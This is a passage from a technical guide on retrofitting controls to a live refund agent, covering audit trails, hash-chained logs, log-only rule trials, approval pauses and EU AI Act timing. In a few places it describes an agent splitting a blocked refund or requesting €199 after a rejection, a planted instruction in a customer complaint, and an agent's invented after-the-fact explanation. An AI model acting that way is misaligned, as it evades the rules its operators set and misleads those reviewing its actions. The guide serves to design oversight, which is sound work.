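Stopping the agent entirely makes sense when an attack is under way, or when a single action could cause a loss the company can't absorb and nobody can quickly restrict the agent's key. In milder cases, withdrawing one tool is enough. Stopping can do damage if it interrupts runs halfway, so the company has to plan what happens to unfinished work.

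### Official guidance on the order

On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA announced joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners (CISA, 2026). The guidance follows a system from design to operation, and assumes that an organisation gives an agent little autonomy at first and increases it in phases. It doesn't set out an order for adding controls to an agent that already has full access.

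The guidance still helps with the early steps. An appendix lists security measures to have in place before implementing agents, including least privilege and credentials that expire when the job is done. A company that skipped these measures can treat them as overdue, which is a reason to fix credentials early. The agencies also advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is required.

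Singapore's framework, now at version 1.5, puts limiting risks first, followed by human accountability, technical controls, and users' responsibilities. IMDA prefers fixed limits, such as access controls, to instructions in a prompt. Where the limits are less reliable, it recommends more monitoring or human review to catch failures. This is consistent with putting credential controls in before approvals. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

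IMDA's main evidence is company practice. Before its IT support agent went live, the automation company Dayos scored each type of ticket by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The agent handles 60% of tickets by itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes. The case study reports $121,000 a year in licence savings but no error rates.

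One of Dayos's classifications also shows how easily a company can misjudge reversibility. Dayos puts password resets in the automated tier because it considers them fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset can't undo what that person has already read. Asking the requester to confirm the fix wouldn't help, because the requester is the impostor. Changes to payout details have the same problem, since staff can correct the account number in seconds but may never recover the money.

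In another IMDA case study, the drug company MSD is building policy enforcement into its AI gateway before it enables higher levels of autonomy. That order makes sense when a company hasn't granted the autonomy yet. The shop gave its agents autonomy months ago, so it needs some way to contain them while it builds the gateway.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* comes closest to a procedure. It has five steps:

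1. Sort actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers.
2. Filter out policy violations automatically.
3. Build the approval workflow.
4. Add timeouts and backup reviewers.
5. Log every oversight decision.

Logging comes late in AWS's five steps, which may not matter for a new agent because the company can finish them all before launch. But a company that applied them one by one to a live agent would have no record of its first approvals. The notify tier, where the action goes ahead and an operator is told, could suit the shop's refunds from €50 to €200, which aren't worth a full review. AWS cites no evidence for the steps or their order.

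The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work specifically on agents. Koch cites an AI Agent Standards Initiative and a first public draft on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, both from February 2026. The draft's subject corresponds to the inventory and credential steps. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework sets goals and responsibilities but, as Koch points out, contains no rules that software could execute.

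Existing measurements cover individual controls. Koch cites ToolSafe, in which checks on each step cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10%. He also cites WebGuard, in which frontier models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions. Newer models may do better, but neither result shows whether a company should record, contain or approve first. The joint guidance relies on invented scenarios, and according to it, gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". None of this guidance tests one order against another on live agents, so the case for any order, including the sequence above, rests on dependencies and estimated losses.

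### How the law can change the order

A legal duty can move a control forward regardless of how much money it saves. The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it. Both duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A shop that builds an agent and uses it under its own name would normally be both provider and deployer.

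The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Paying refunds doesn't obviously belong to any high-risk category, but the Act's high-risk duties could apply if the shop let its agent decide who may pay in instalments. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) points out that judging whether individuals are creditworthy is high-risk. The Act would then require human oversight of instalment decisions, even though they would come last in a ranking by loss per reviewer-hour because wrongly refusing somebody a €40 plan costs the shop almost nothing. A high-risk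 system that first goes into service after the relevant date also needs its logs, overseers and means of stopping from the first day, so these controls couldn't be added gradually.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly on or after the date when the high-risk duties begin. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to a recital to the amendment, the provider must comply fully after a significant design change, including with the conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

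It is unclear whether adding oversight counts as such a change. Neither the amended article nor that recital defines "significant". Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. On a literal reading, a new pause point affects compliance with Article 14, even though the effect is an improvement. The opposing argument is that lawmakers can't have meant to penalise a company for making an old system safer. Regulators haven't yet had to decide, because the duties don't apply yet.

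Where a control sits probably matters. A key with fewer permissions, a firewall rule or a log kept by the payment service arguably doesn't change the design of the AI system. It is harder to say the same of a new approval tool inside the agent's loop.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by making changes early, because only changes from the start date onwards count. For an Annex III system, a company that completes its design changes before 2 December 2027 keeps the exemption on either reading. That is a reason to do any work on the agent's own code before then, even where the sequence would put it later. After that date, companies have a perverse incentive to leave old agents unsupervised, because adding a pause point may lose them an exemption they would otherwise keep.

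## How is an audit trail added to an agent that never kept one?

The shop's payment ledger already lists every refund, with its amount, the receiving account, the time and the key used to authorise it. It doesn't show which complaint led to a refund, which rule allowed it, or whether a person approved it. It also omits refused requests. An audit trail has to supply these facts and link every refund to the request behind it.

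### What each record contains

The table lists the fields a record needs, with invented values for a €240 refund. The amount is above €200, so the agent had to wait for approval.

| Field | Question it answers | Record of the €240 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Run and tool call | Which actions belong together? | Run 58213, call 2 |
| Agent and version | Which software acted? | Refund agent, version 3.2 |
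| On whose behalf | Who asked for this? | Customer 7741, in complaint 90352 |
| Tool and arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | Issue refund: order 61877, €240, original card |
| Rule version | Which rule applied at the time? | Refunds above €200, version 4 |
| Verdict | What did the rule decide? | Hold for approval |
| Reviewer | Who made the decision, and what was it? | M. Okafor, approved |
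| Result | What happened in the end? | Paid, ledger entry 448120 |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | 14 September 2026: requested 14:02:10, approved 14:09:41, paid 14:09:43 |

The version number should change whenever the model, the standing instructions or the code changes, because any of them can alter what the agent does. The rule needs a version number too. Without one, if the shop raises its threshold to €300 in November, someone reading this record in December will wonder why a €240 refund had to wait.

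The gateway has to write this record in stages, because the reviewer decided seven minutes after the request. It writes one entry for the request and the verdict, a second for the reviewer's decision and a third for the payment, all with the same run and call numbers. To test whether such evidence is complete, Koch suggests asking whether a third party could determine which policy applied, whether the check really ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision.

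### The agent's stated reasons

The table has no field for the agent's reasons because nothing checks them against the computation that produced the action. If asked why it refunded €240, the model might answer that the parcel arrived late, but it would be generating that answer after the event, as the Replit agent did when it claimed it had panicked. Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is also unchecked. If a fraudster hid an instruction in the complaint, the model could follow that instruction and still give the late parcel as its reason.

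The shop can test a stated reason by replaying the run with one fact changed and the payment tool disconnected. If the agent still requests the refund when the delivery record shows that the parcel arrived on time, lateness probably wasn't the reason. The shop should repeat the replay several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Replaying a run requires its original inputs, so these are more useful to an investigator than the agent's explanation. The shop should label the explanation as text the model produced, but it can still provide a lead, for example when it mentions an order that the agent never looked up.

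### Collecting records from a running agent

The first step is to give the refund agent its own identity. If it shares a payment key with the program that runs the nightly payments, nobody can tell the two programs' payments apart by key. An administrator creates a separate key with the agent's narrower permissions, switches the agent to it, and watches the ledger until no more refunds appear under the old key. The administrator can then remove the old key's permission to issue refunds without stopping the nightly payments.

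A key identifies the agent but not the person it is acting for. The harness has to pass on that person's identity separately, and should take it from the customer's login or the ticket system. If the model supplied the identity, a fraudster could write another customer's number in a complaint and the trail would name the wrong person.

Every system that a run touches must also record the same identifier for that run. The harness creates run number 58213 when the complaint arrives and attaches it to each tool call. The gateway copies the number into its own record and forwards it to the payment service, which stores it in the refund's reference field. A search for 58213 finds the complaint, the order lookup, the approval and the payment. If the payment service has no suitable field, the shop has to match entries by order number, amount and time, which fails when one order has two €35 refunds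 in the same minute.

The shop should collect records at the gateway before it changes much of the agent's code. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats and tools for recording what software does. Its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers add recording to each new AI framework. They find suitable places to attach it, map the framework's operations to standard fields, test the result, and maintain it as the framework changes. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

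A gateway avoids most of that work. *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a product in public preview that records each model or tool call passing through it. Tool records include the identity behind the call and whether the call completed, failed or was "denied by policy".

TrueFoundry also sells a gateway, but Wang (2026), writing for the company in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, acknowledges that a gateway misses planning and tool work inside the application, as well as any call that bypasses it. Engineers have to record those elsewhere. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that captures traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. The shop might use it to discover that the agent's machine calls the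 payment service directly. The shop would still need to get the rule version and the reviewer's name from its own approval software.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the fields in AI agents' records, so one search works on records from different vendors that follow them. A span is the record of a single operation, such as a tool call, and the linked spans from one run form a trace.

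The conventions aren't finished. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development", and a notice on its site, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search that uses only the old name misses newer records. An audit trail may have to stay readable for years, so the shop should note which version of the conventions each record follows and keep a table that maps old names to new ones.

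OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from before the move, has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier that could hold the run number. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier, but the call's arguments and results are optional and marked as potentially sensitive. With the default settings, the shop would have a record that its agent called the refund tool at 14:02, but not that it asked for €240.

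The fields for a tool call also leave out the person the agent acted for, the rule version, the verdict and the reviewer. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* similarly criticises the spec for showing a developer which software ran but not showing an auditor who authorised it or under what constraints. For now the conventions are a reasonable format for about half of the record, and the shop can add custom fields for the missing items, which Wang advises keeping alongside the standard ones.

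### Detecting altered records

A hash chain makes later changes to the trail detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the content of entry n, H is the hash function, and hₙ is the resulting hash. The three entries for the €240 refund might look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

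| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €240 refund requested, held | 0000 | 9c1e |
| 2 | M. Okafor approved | 9c1e | 47ab |
| 3 | Paid, ledger entry 448120 | 47ab | d052 |

If somebody changes €240 to €24 in entry 1, that entry's hash is no longer 9c1e. Entry 2 still contains 9c1e, so verification fails. If somebody deletes entry 2 instead, verification also fails because entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has.

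A forger who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash, and the file will still pass the check. Deleting entry 3, the last one, also leaves a valid chain of two. The shop can detect both by copying the latest hash every hour to a place that neither the agent nor the trail's administrators can alter. If the copy is d052 and the file now ends in 47ab, something is missing from the end. Entries added since the last copy could still be forged or deleted unnoticed.

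A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. If a colleague used Okafor's login, the chain preserves the false approval unchanged. It also can't prove that the gateway recorded every action, because a refund that never reached the gateway leaves no gap in the chain.

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) used hash-chained logs in a simulation of credit screening. When a rule changed, software proposed new configurations for the screening agent. A gate tested each proposal on past cases and wrote its decision to the log before any change took effect. One entry records why the gate rejected a proposal that would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong. Keeping rejected proposals in the log lets an examiner check whether the gate works.

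All 540 logs, containing 43,814 records, passed verification. The paper reports no test in which somebody altered a record, so the result confirms that the software wrote consistent chains but not that it can detect tampering. The records describe proposed configuration changes, not an agent's daily actions, and the simulated agent was a fixed rule with random errors in 2% of cases, not a language model. Akhtyamov adds that a log of this kind doesn't make a hosted model's behaviour reproducible, because the provider may change the model or a tool may return different data.

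Evidence on agents that change systems is generally thin. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agents that help run computer networks and IT services. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or act in a closed loop.

### Finding missing records

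To find actions that the gateway never recorded, the shop needs a source independent of the trail. It can use the system of record, the service that holds the authoritative account of a fact, which for refunds is the payment ledger:

coverage = agent's actions in the audit trail ÷ agent's actions in the system of record

If the ledger shows 1,200 refunds by the agent in a day and the trail contains 1,140 of them, coverage is 95%. The agent made the other 60 by a route the trail doesn't cover, unless the recording software lost their records. The shop can sort the missing refunds by key, hour and originating machine. If all 60 came from one machine between 2 and 3 a.m., the cause may be a forgotten retry script that still calls the payment service directly. The shop can then route that script's calls through the gateway or cut off its access.

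Coverage of 95% can hide a serious gap. Each day the shop pays 60 refunds above €200, which need approval, and those could be exactly the refunds missing from the trail. Missing payout changes are even harder to notice, because overall coverage would still be 99.2% if the trail contained all 1,200 refunds and none of the ten payout changes. The shop should calculate coverage separately for each type of action.

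The comparison should also match entries one by one, because totals can agree by accident. If the gateway recorded 60 retries twice and missed 60 other refunds, both totals would still be 1,200. Matching the trail back to the ledger finds entries for payments that the ledger doesn't contain.

To measure the audit trail's coverage of refunds, the shop needs to know which refunds the agent made. If it counts only those made with the agent's new key, it misses any the agent makes with an old one, and coverage looks perfect when it isn't. It is safer to start with every refund in the ledger and subtract those made by known employees or other programs. The shop could check messages against a different record, such as the email provider's delivery log, and order lookups against the order database's access log, if the database keeps one.

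### Should an action wait for its record?

Ordinary monitoring tools are built to lose records rather than delay the application. OpenTelemetry's collector, a program that receives records and forwards them to storage, retries when the storage is unavailable. By default, according to OpenTelemetry, it drops the oldest records in the queue after five minutes of retrying. The shop's agent makes 50 refunds an hour, so a six-hour outage would lose the records of almost 300. Crashes can lose records too. Dash0, a monitoring vendor, sent 100 traces to a collector that held them in memory, terminated it, and recovered none after the restart. Saving the queue to disk guards against this loss.

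Companies also discard records on purpose. Snowflake, which sells storage for such records, reports that teams often keep only a sample to save money. A 10% sample may be enough to find out why an agent is slow, but it has a 90% chance of missing the one refund a customer disputes. The audit trail therefore needs a path to storage that is separate from the debugging data and exempt from sampling.

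Even on that path, the shop has to decide whether the agent may act before the record is saved. If the payment goes out first and the gateway then crashes, the shop has a payment with no record. It is better to save the request first, because a crash then leaves a request with no result, and somebody can check the ledger to see whether the payment went through. The drawback is that the agent can't issue refunds while the storage is down.

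The shop can make different choices for different actions. Refunds above €200 and payout changes could wait until the main storage confirms the entry. Together they total 70 a day, so an hour's outage would delay about three, and the large refunds already wait minutes for a reviewer. Smaller refunds could go ahead once the gateway has saved the entry to its own disk. If that disk fails, the ledger still shows the payments.

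### The months before recording began

The trail can't cover the months when the agent ran without one, but the shop can preserve the records that remain from that period. It should first suspend the automatic deletion of old debugging logs, support tickets and access logs, as far as privacy rules permit. It can then archive them and put the archive's hash in the trail's first entry, together with the start date and the number of the last ledger entry made before the trail began. Anyone can later use the hash to check whether the archive has changed since that day, but not whether the records were changed before then.

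Staff can reconstruct part of a record from this material. The ledger gives the amount and time, the ticket gives the complaint, and the software release history may give the agent's version. Staff can't recover a rule, verdict or reviewer, because there was none. Reconstructed records belong in a separate file that lists the source of each field. If staff inserted them into the trail with their original dates, a reader would mistake them for entries made at the time.

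Reconstructing everything would rarely be worth the effort. In 90 days the agent paid 108,000 refunds but changed payout details only 900 times. At the 0.5% error rate assumed earlier, four or five of those changes were wrong, and each may still be sending a customer's money to the wrong account. At three minutes each, checking all 900 would take 45 hours and cost €1,350, less than the assumed €2,000 loss from a single wrong change. Difficult cases would need the longer phone check.

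### Full records and privacy

An investigator wants the full text of every complaint, but complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes the illness that made somebody miss a delivery. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software shouldn't capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Where privacy or volume is a concern in production, they recommend storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace, so that different people can have access to each.

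The shop can do the same by recording only the complaint's number and a hash of its text in the entry for the €240 refund, and keeping the text itself in a restricted store. It can then delete a complaint without breaking the chain, which it couldn't do if the text were in the entry. For short items such as account numbers, a plain hash gives little protection, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, provided the shop keeps the value with the content and deletes both together.

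Choosing a retention period means trading evidence against privacy. EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, while the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. Suppose customers can dispute a refund decision for 120 days and the shop deletes complaints after 30. On day 90 it can prove that Okafor approved €240 under version 4 of the rule, but it can't show whether the complaint justified her decision. Keeping the text for the full dispute period would solve that, but the shop would then hold thousands of undisputed complaints for three more months. It could shorten the period for refunds under €50, where a dispute costs it little, and keep the evidence for payout changes longest.

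## How can a rule be tried on live traffic before it blocks anything?

Suppose the shop wants its gateway to refuse any refund above €200 that doesn't go back to the card the customer paid with. The rule would stop a fraudster from diverting money to a new card, but it would also block refunds to honest customers whose old card has expired. The shop doesn't know how many such customers there are, so it can first run the rule in log-only mode to count them. In this mode, the gateway checks every live request against the rule and records the result without blocking the refund.

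### One rule or the whole engine

Amazon's AgentCore has two log-only settings that are easy to confuse. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that one applies to a single policy and the other to the whole policy engine. If the shop sets only the card rule to log-only, the engine still enforces every other rule. If it sets the engine to log-only, the gateway lets every request through, including payout changes, even though the rule banning them is set to enforce.

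The engine-wide setting is useful while a gateway is new and the shop may have left out a permit the agent needs. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises testing in log-only mode first to avoid unintended denials. Once the shop enforces any rule, it should observe each new one individually.

The engine decides each request using only the enforced rules, but it also evaluates the observed rules on the same request. For each observed rule, it reports how many requests the rule matched and how many decisions the rule would have changed. Suppose an enforced rule refuses refunds to accounts flagged for fraud, and on one day the card rule matches 12 refunds, two of them to flagged accounts. The card rule would have changed only ten decisions, because the engine refused the other two anyway.

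The count of changed decisions can mislead a team that is removing access. Suppose the agent has a broad permit for all four tools, and the shop wants to replace it with a permit for three, leaving out payout changes. In log-only mode the narrower permit changes no decisions, because the broad one already allows those three tools. The refusals begin only when the shop deletes the broad permit. To see them in advance, the shop has to write a log-only rule that forbids payout changes, since one forbid overrides any number of permits.

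### From creation to enforcement

AgentCore enforces new rules by default, so an administrator who wants to test a rule first has to select log-only mode when creating it. In that mode, the engine records which requests the rule matches. It also counts incomplete evaluations, and if there are many of them, a zero in the other counts means little.

Over ten days, the card rule would have changed 100 decisions. Staff check all of them in about five hours and find that 85 involved honest customers with expired cards. The shop decides this is too many, so it narrows the rule to refunds above €500, accepting that it will miss smaller frauds, and starts a new trial.

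To promote a rule, the administrator changes one setting from log-only to active. The rule keeps its name and text, and the change takes effect within a few seconds. If the rule causes trouble, the administrator can switch it back to log-only, and the engine will keep recording its verdicts. Log-only mode can't show how the agent responds when a rule actually blocks it. For example, the agent might split a blocked refund into smaller ones. Evaluating a rule also takes time and costs money, even when the rule blocks nothing.

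### How much a zero count proves

AWS treats a sustained zero in the count of changed decisions as the sign that promotion won't block current traffic. How strong a sign it is depends on the number of requests. If a rule would change a fraction p of decisions, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a zero is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

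If none of n requests has a changed decision, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed decisions is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked.

Ten days of refunds above €200 give 600 requests and a bound of 0.5%, while two weeks of payout changes give only 140 requests and a bound of 2.1%. At 60 refunds a day, a rate of 0.5% means one changed decision about every three days. To be confident of fewer than one a month, the shop would need about three months without any. This holds however busy the agent is, because more requests lower the bound on the rate per request but also increase the number of requests that rate applies to each month.

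The bound also assumes that the requests are independent and resemble future ones. If the 600 refunds came from 200 customers who each made three similar requests, the shop has learned little more than it would from 200 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 1.5%. A September trial contains no Christmas returns, so the bound may not hold for them. The shop can calculate the bound for a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for age groups in drug trials. If only 50 of the 600 refunds went to business customers, the bound for them is 6%.

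A zero count doesn't show that the rule would catch a wrong action, because a short trial may not contain one. A live trial also takes too long for rare actions. The shop would need 60 days of payout changes to reach the 0.5% bound it gets for large refunds in ten. With the payment service disconnected, it can instead run the past 90 days' 900 payout changes through the rule in an afternoon. If the replay produces no changed decisions, the bound is 0.33%. If staff have already found the four or five wrong changes expected among the 900, the replay also shows whether the rule would have stopped them. The shop has to rebuild the old requests from ledger entries and tickets, so it can't replay a rule that depends on facts missing from both.

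Some cases may not have happened yet, so staff have to construct them. For a limit of €200, they could try refunds of exactly €200 and €200.01, an amount in cents, an empty currency field and a negative amount. If the rule reads 20,000 cents as €20,000, a single constructed case will expose the mistake. But constructed cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they aren't a random sample of real traffic. Thirty passes out of thirty show only that the rule handles those thirty cases, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply.

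### Choosing a threshold for a risk score

Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to include checks for harmful content and exposed personal or confidential information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Each check returns a confidence score, and the policy forbids requests that score above a chosen threshold. The threshold needs to be low enough to stop harmful requests but not so low that it blocks legitimate ones.

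AWS recommends starting in log-only mode with a reasonable guess at the threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic. The team then compares the scores with a person's labels of whether each request was harmful. A team without labels can label a sample of requests with high, middle and low scores. AWS's guide is inconsistent about whether the score metric covers every request or only those that match the rule. Starting with a threshold near zero avoids this problem because nearly every request then matches, and log-only mode still blocks none of them.

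Suppose the shop has a rule that scores complaints from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud, and it scores 12,000 refund requests in ten days. Staff label samples from four score bands.

| Score | Requests | Labelled | Fraudulent in the sample | Estimated fraudulent in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 450 | 150 | 10 | 30 |
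| Below 0.4 | 11,400 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The shop can use these estimates to calculate precision, the share of blocked requests that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of fraudulent requests that the rule blocks. The last column assumes that a fraud costs €100 and that refusing an honest customer costs €25.

| Threshold | Blocked | Fraudulent | Honest | Precision | Recall | Net saving in ten days |
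|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 40% | €3,750 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 70 | 80 | 47% | 70% | €5,000 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 100 | 500 | 17% | 100% | −€2,500 |

If the rule refuses requests, a threshold of 0.6 is the best of the three, even though more than half the customers it blocks are honest. The answer changes if the rule holds requests for a reviewer, because honest customers then wait but still get their money. At €1.50 per review, a threshold of 0.4 would cost €900 and prevent up to €10,000 in fraud, while 0.6 would cost €225 and prevent up to €7,000. The shop should therefore decide what the rule does with suspicious requests before choosing the threshold.

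The recall of 100% is the least reliable figure in the table. Staff found no fraud among 300 low-scoring requests, which puts the fraud rate in that band below 1%. But the band has 11,400 requests, so it could still contain up to 114 frauds, more than staff found in all the other bands together. With 114 missed frauds, recall would be 47% at a threshold of 0.4 and 33% at 0.6. Lowering the possible number to about 11 would take 3,000 labels from that band, or 150 hours at three minutes each. Precision at 0.6 and 0.8 doesn't have this problem, because staff labelled every request above those thresholds.

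### GitHub's ladder, up and down

Log-only mode tests a rule while the agent keeps acting. It is also possible to withhold the agent's actions and test the agent. GitHub (2026) opened Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents on jobs such as sorting bug reports, to public preview on 11 June. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes how teams usually give such a workflow more freedom:

1. Report only: the workflow reports and changes nothing.
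2. Staged: the workflow proposes specific changes, and people inspect them.
3. Shadow evaluation: the workflow makes real changes to a safe copy.
4. Direct writes: the workflow changes the live system.

In staged mode, the software shows a preview of each change, including the full text, instead of making it, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*. People can judge from the preview whether the agent's decisions are sensible, but not whether the changes would work. Shadow evaluation tests permissions, duplicate actions and simultaneous changes. GitHub also advises saving the workflow's predictions when they are made, rather than reconstructing them later from logs.

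GitHub describes only how to move an agent up the rungs to more autonomy. The refund agent has been on the top rung for months, so tightening its controls means moving it down. This is harder in one respect, because the shop has to find people to do whatever the agent stops doing, whereas on the way up staff are still doing the work the agent hasn't taken over. Staging the payout changes would give staff ten proposals a day to check and carry out, but staging every refund would take about 60 hours of staff time a day.

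GitHub lets a team stage one type of output and leave the others live, and the shop could do the same with payout changes. The shop should be careful with actions that depend on each other. If it staged refunds but left messages live, customers would receive confirmations of refunds that nobody had paid. The shadow rung is also useful on the way down, for testing the new control. Before moving live refunds to the gateway, the shop can send copies of the requests through it to a test payment service to check that the new key works and that a retry doesn't pay twice.

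### Rules left in observation for years

Security engineers used log-only modes long before AI agents. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs the actions it would otherwise deny. An administrator can apply it to one type of process or to the whole machine. Making the whole machine permissive to get one program working removes SELinux's protection from all the others. Users won't complain because everything still works, so somebody has to check the setting deliberately.

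A content security policy is a list of the sources from which a web page may load scripts, images and other material. In report-only mode, the browser reports violations without blocking them. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), examined archived copies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 449 sites that tried content restrictions in report-only mode, 251, or 56%, never enforced any policy. Other sites kept revising their lists for months before giving up. Some of those 251 trials may have been useful, since an operator who learns that a policy would break the site is right not to enforce it, but the site remains as exposed as it was before the trial.

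DMARC, a standard against forged email, lets a domain owner ask receiving mail servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail its checks, or to take no action while the owner collects reports. Three counts from the summer of 2026 found many domains at the no-action stage. Helme's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) found 51.4% of sites with a DMARC record there. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found only 46.9% fully enforcing DMARC. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* found 64.0% enforcing it among the top 100,000 domains; the other two counts drew on the top million. Helme and Chenard run companies that sell related services, but the records are public and anyone can repeat the counts.

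Many of these domains don't collect reports. The most common record in Berezin's data, found on 58,064 domains, requests no action and gives no address for reports. Berezin attributes much of this to rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024, which required bulk senders to have a DMARC record but not to enforce it. A company that only asks its teams whether each agent has a rule may likewise end up with rules that neither block nor report anything.

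DMARC also used to have a halfway stage, in which the owner asked for stricter treatment of a percentage of failing messages. The revised standard, published on 20 May 2026 (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026), drops this stage. The IETF, which sets internet standards, explains that mail servers usually applied percentages other than 0 and 100 inaccurately. The shop runs its own gateway, so it could still enforce a rule for a tenth of its customers first, provided it checks in the audit trail that the share is a tenth.

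### When to promote a rule

The rule's owner should set a decision date and the conditions for promotion before the trial begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the card rule, they might be:

- The engine has fully evaluated the rule on at least 600 refunds above €200, including a weekend and a month's end.
- Staff have checked every decision the rule would have changed, and the honest refusals would cost less than the fraud it would stop.
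- The rule gives the right verdict on every constructed case.
- Nobody has edited the rule since the trial began.

On the decision date, the owner enforces the rule, revises it and starts a new trial, or deletes it. Helme found that web protections spread when infrastructure companies turned them on by default and stalled when they needed continuing attention. The shop could therefore schedule enforcement to begin automatically on the decision date if the rule has met its conditions, unless the owner stops it.

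If the refusal rate then rises far above the rate in the trial, the owner can demote the card rule while someone finds out why. A rule against payout changes should stay enforced until someone fixes it, because demoting it would let the agent redirect customers' money again.

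## How is a running agent paused, stopped and resumed?

Once the shop enforces its rule that refunds above €200 need approval, about 60 runs a day will pause partway and wait for a person. The software has to save each run's progress, perhaps overnight, and then pay the approved refund exactly once. Paused runs normally continue, but the shop also needs a stop switch for when something goes wrong. The switch works from outside the agent and either ends runs or cuts off their access.

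### One pause, step by step

The €240 refund in run 58213 would go through these steps:

1. The model requests the refund. The harness finds that the rule requires approval and keeps the request back from the payment service.
2. The harness saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can resume later.
3. The process ends or moves on to other complaints, so the waiting run uses no computing time.
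4. The software notifies a reviewer, M. Okafor, and shows her the complaint, the order and the exact refund requested.
5. Okafor's decision arrives, labelled with the number of the request it answers.
6. The software loads the checkpoint and checks that the approval still applies. The amount and card must match, the approval must not have expired, and nobody must have refunded the order in the meantime.
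7. The software sends the refund to the payment service with a key that prevents a second payment.
8. The harness adds the result to the prompt and calls the model, which writes to the customer.

If Okafor refuses, the harness skips the payment and adds her refusal to the prompt. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets the application set the wording of that refusal, according to *Human-in-the-loop*, the company's guide to pauses in the SDK. The wording should specify what the agent may do next, because a model that receives only "rejected" might request €199 instead.

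A checkpoint has to contain more than the conversation. Microsoft says a checkpoint in its Agent Framework includes the state of each component, shared data, messages waiting for the next round of work, and unanswered requests. Developers can keep checkpoints in memory, on a local disk or in a database, but a restart erases those in memory. Microsoft tells developers to treat the storage as a trust boundary. Anyone who could edit a checkpoint after Okafor's approval might change €240 to €2,400. OpenAI warns that the saved state also includes the application's own data, so a payment key kept there would end up in the database too.

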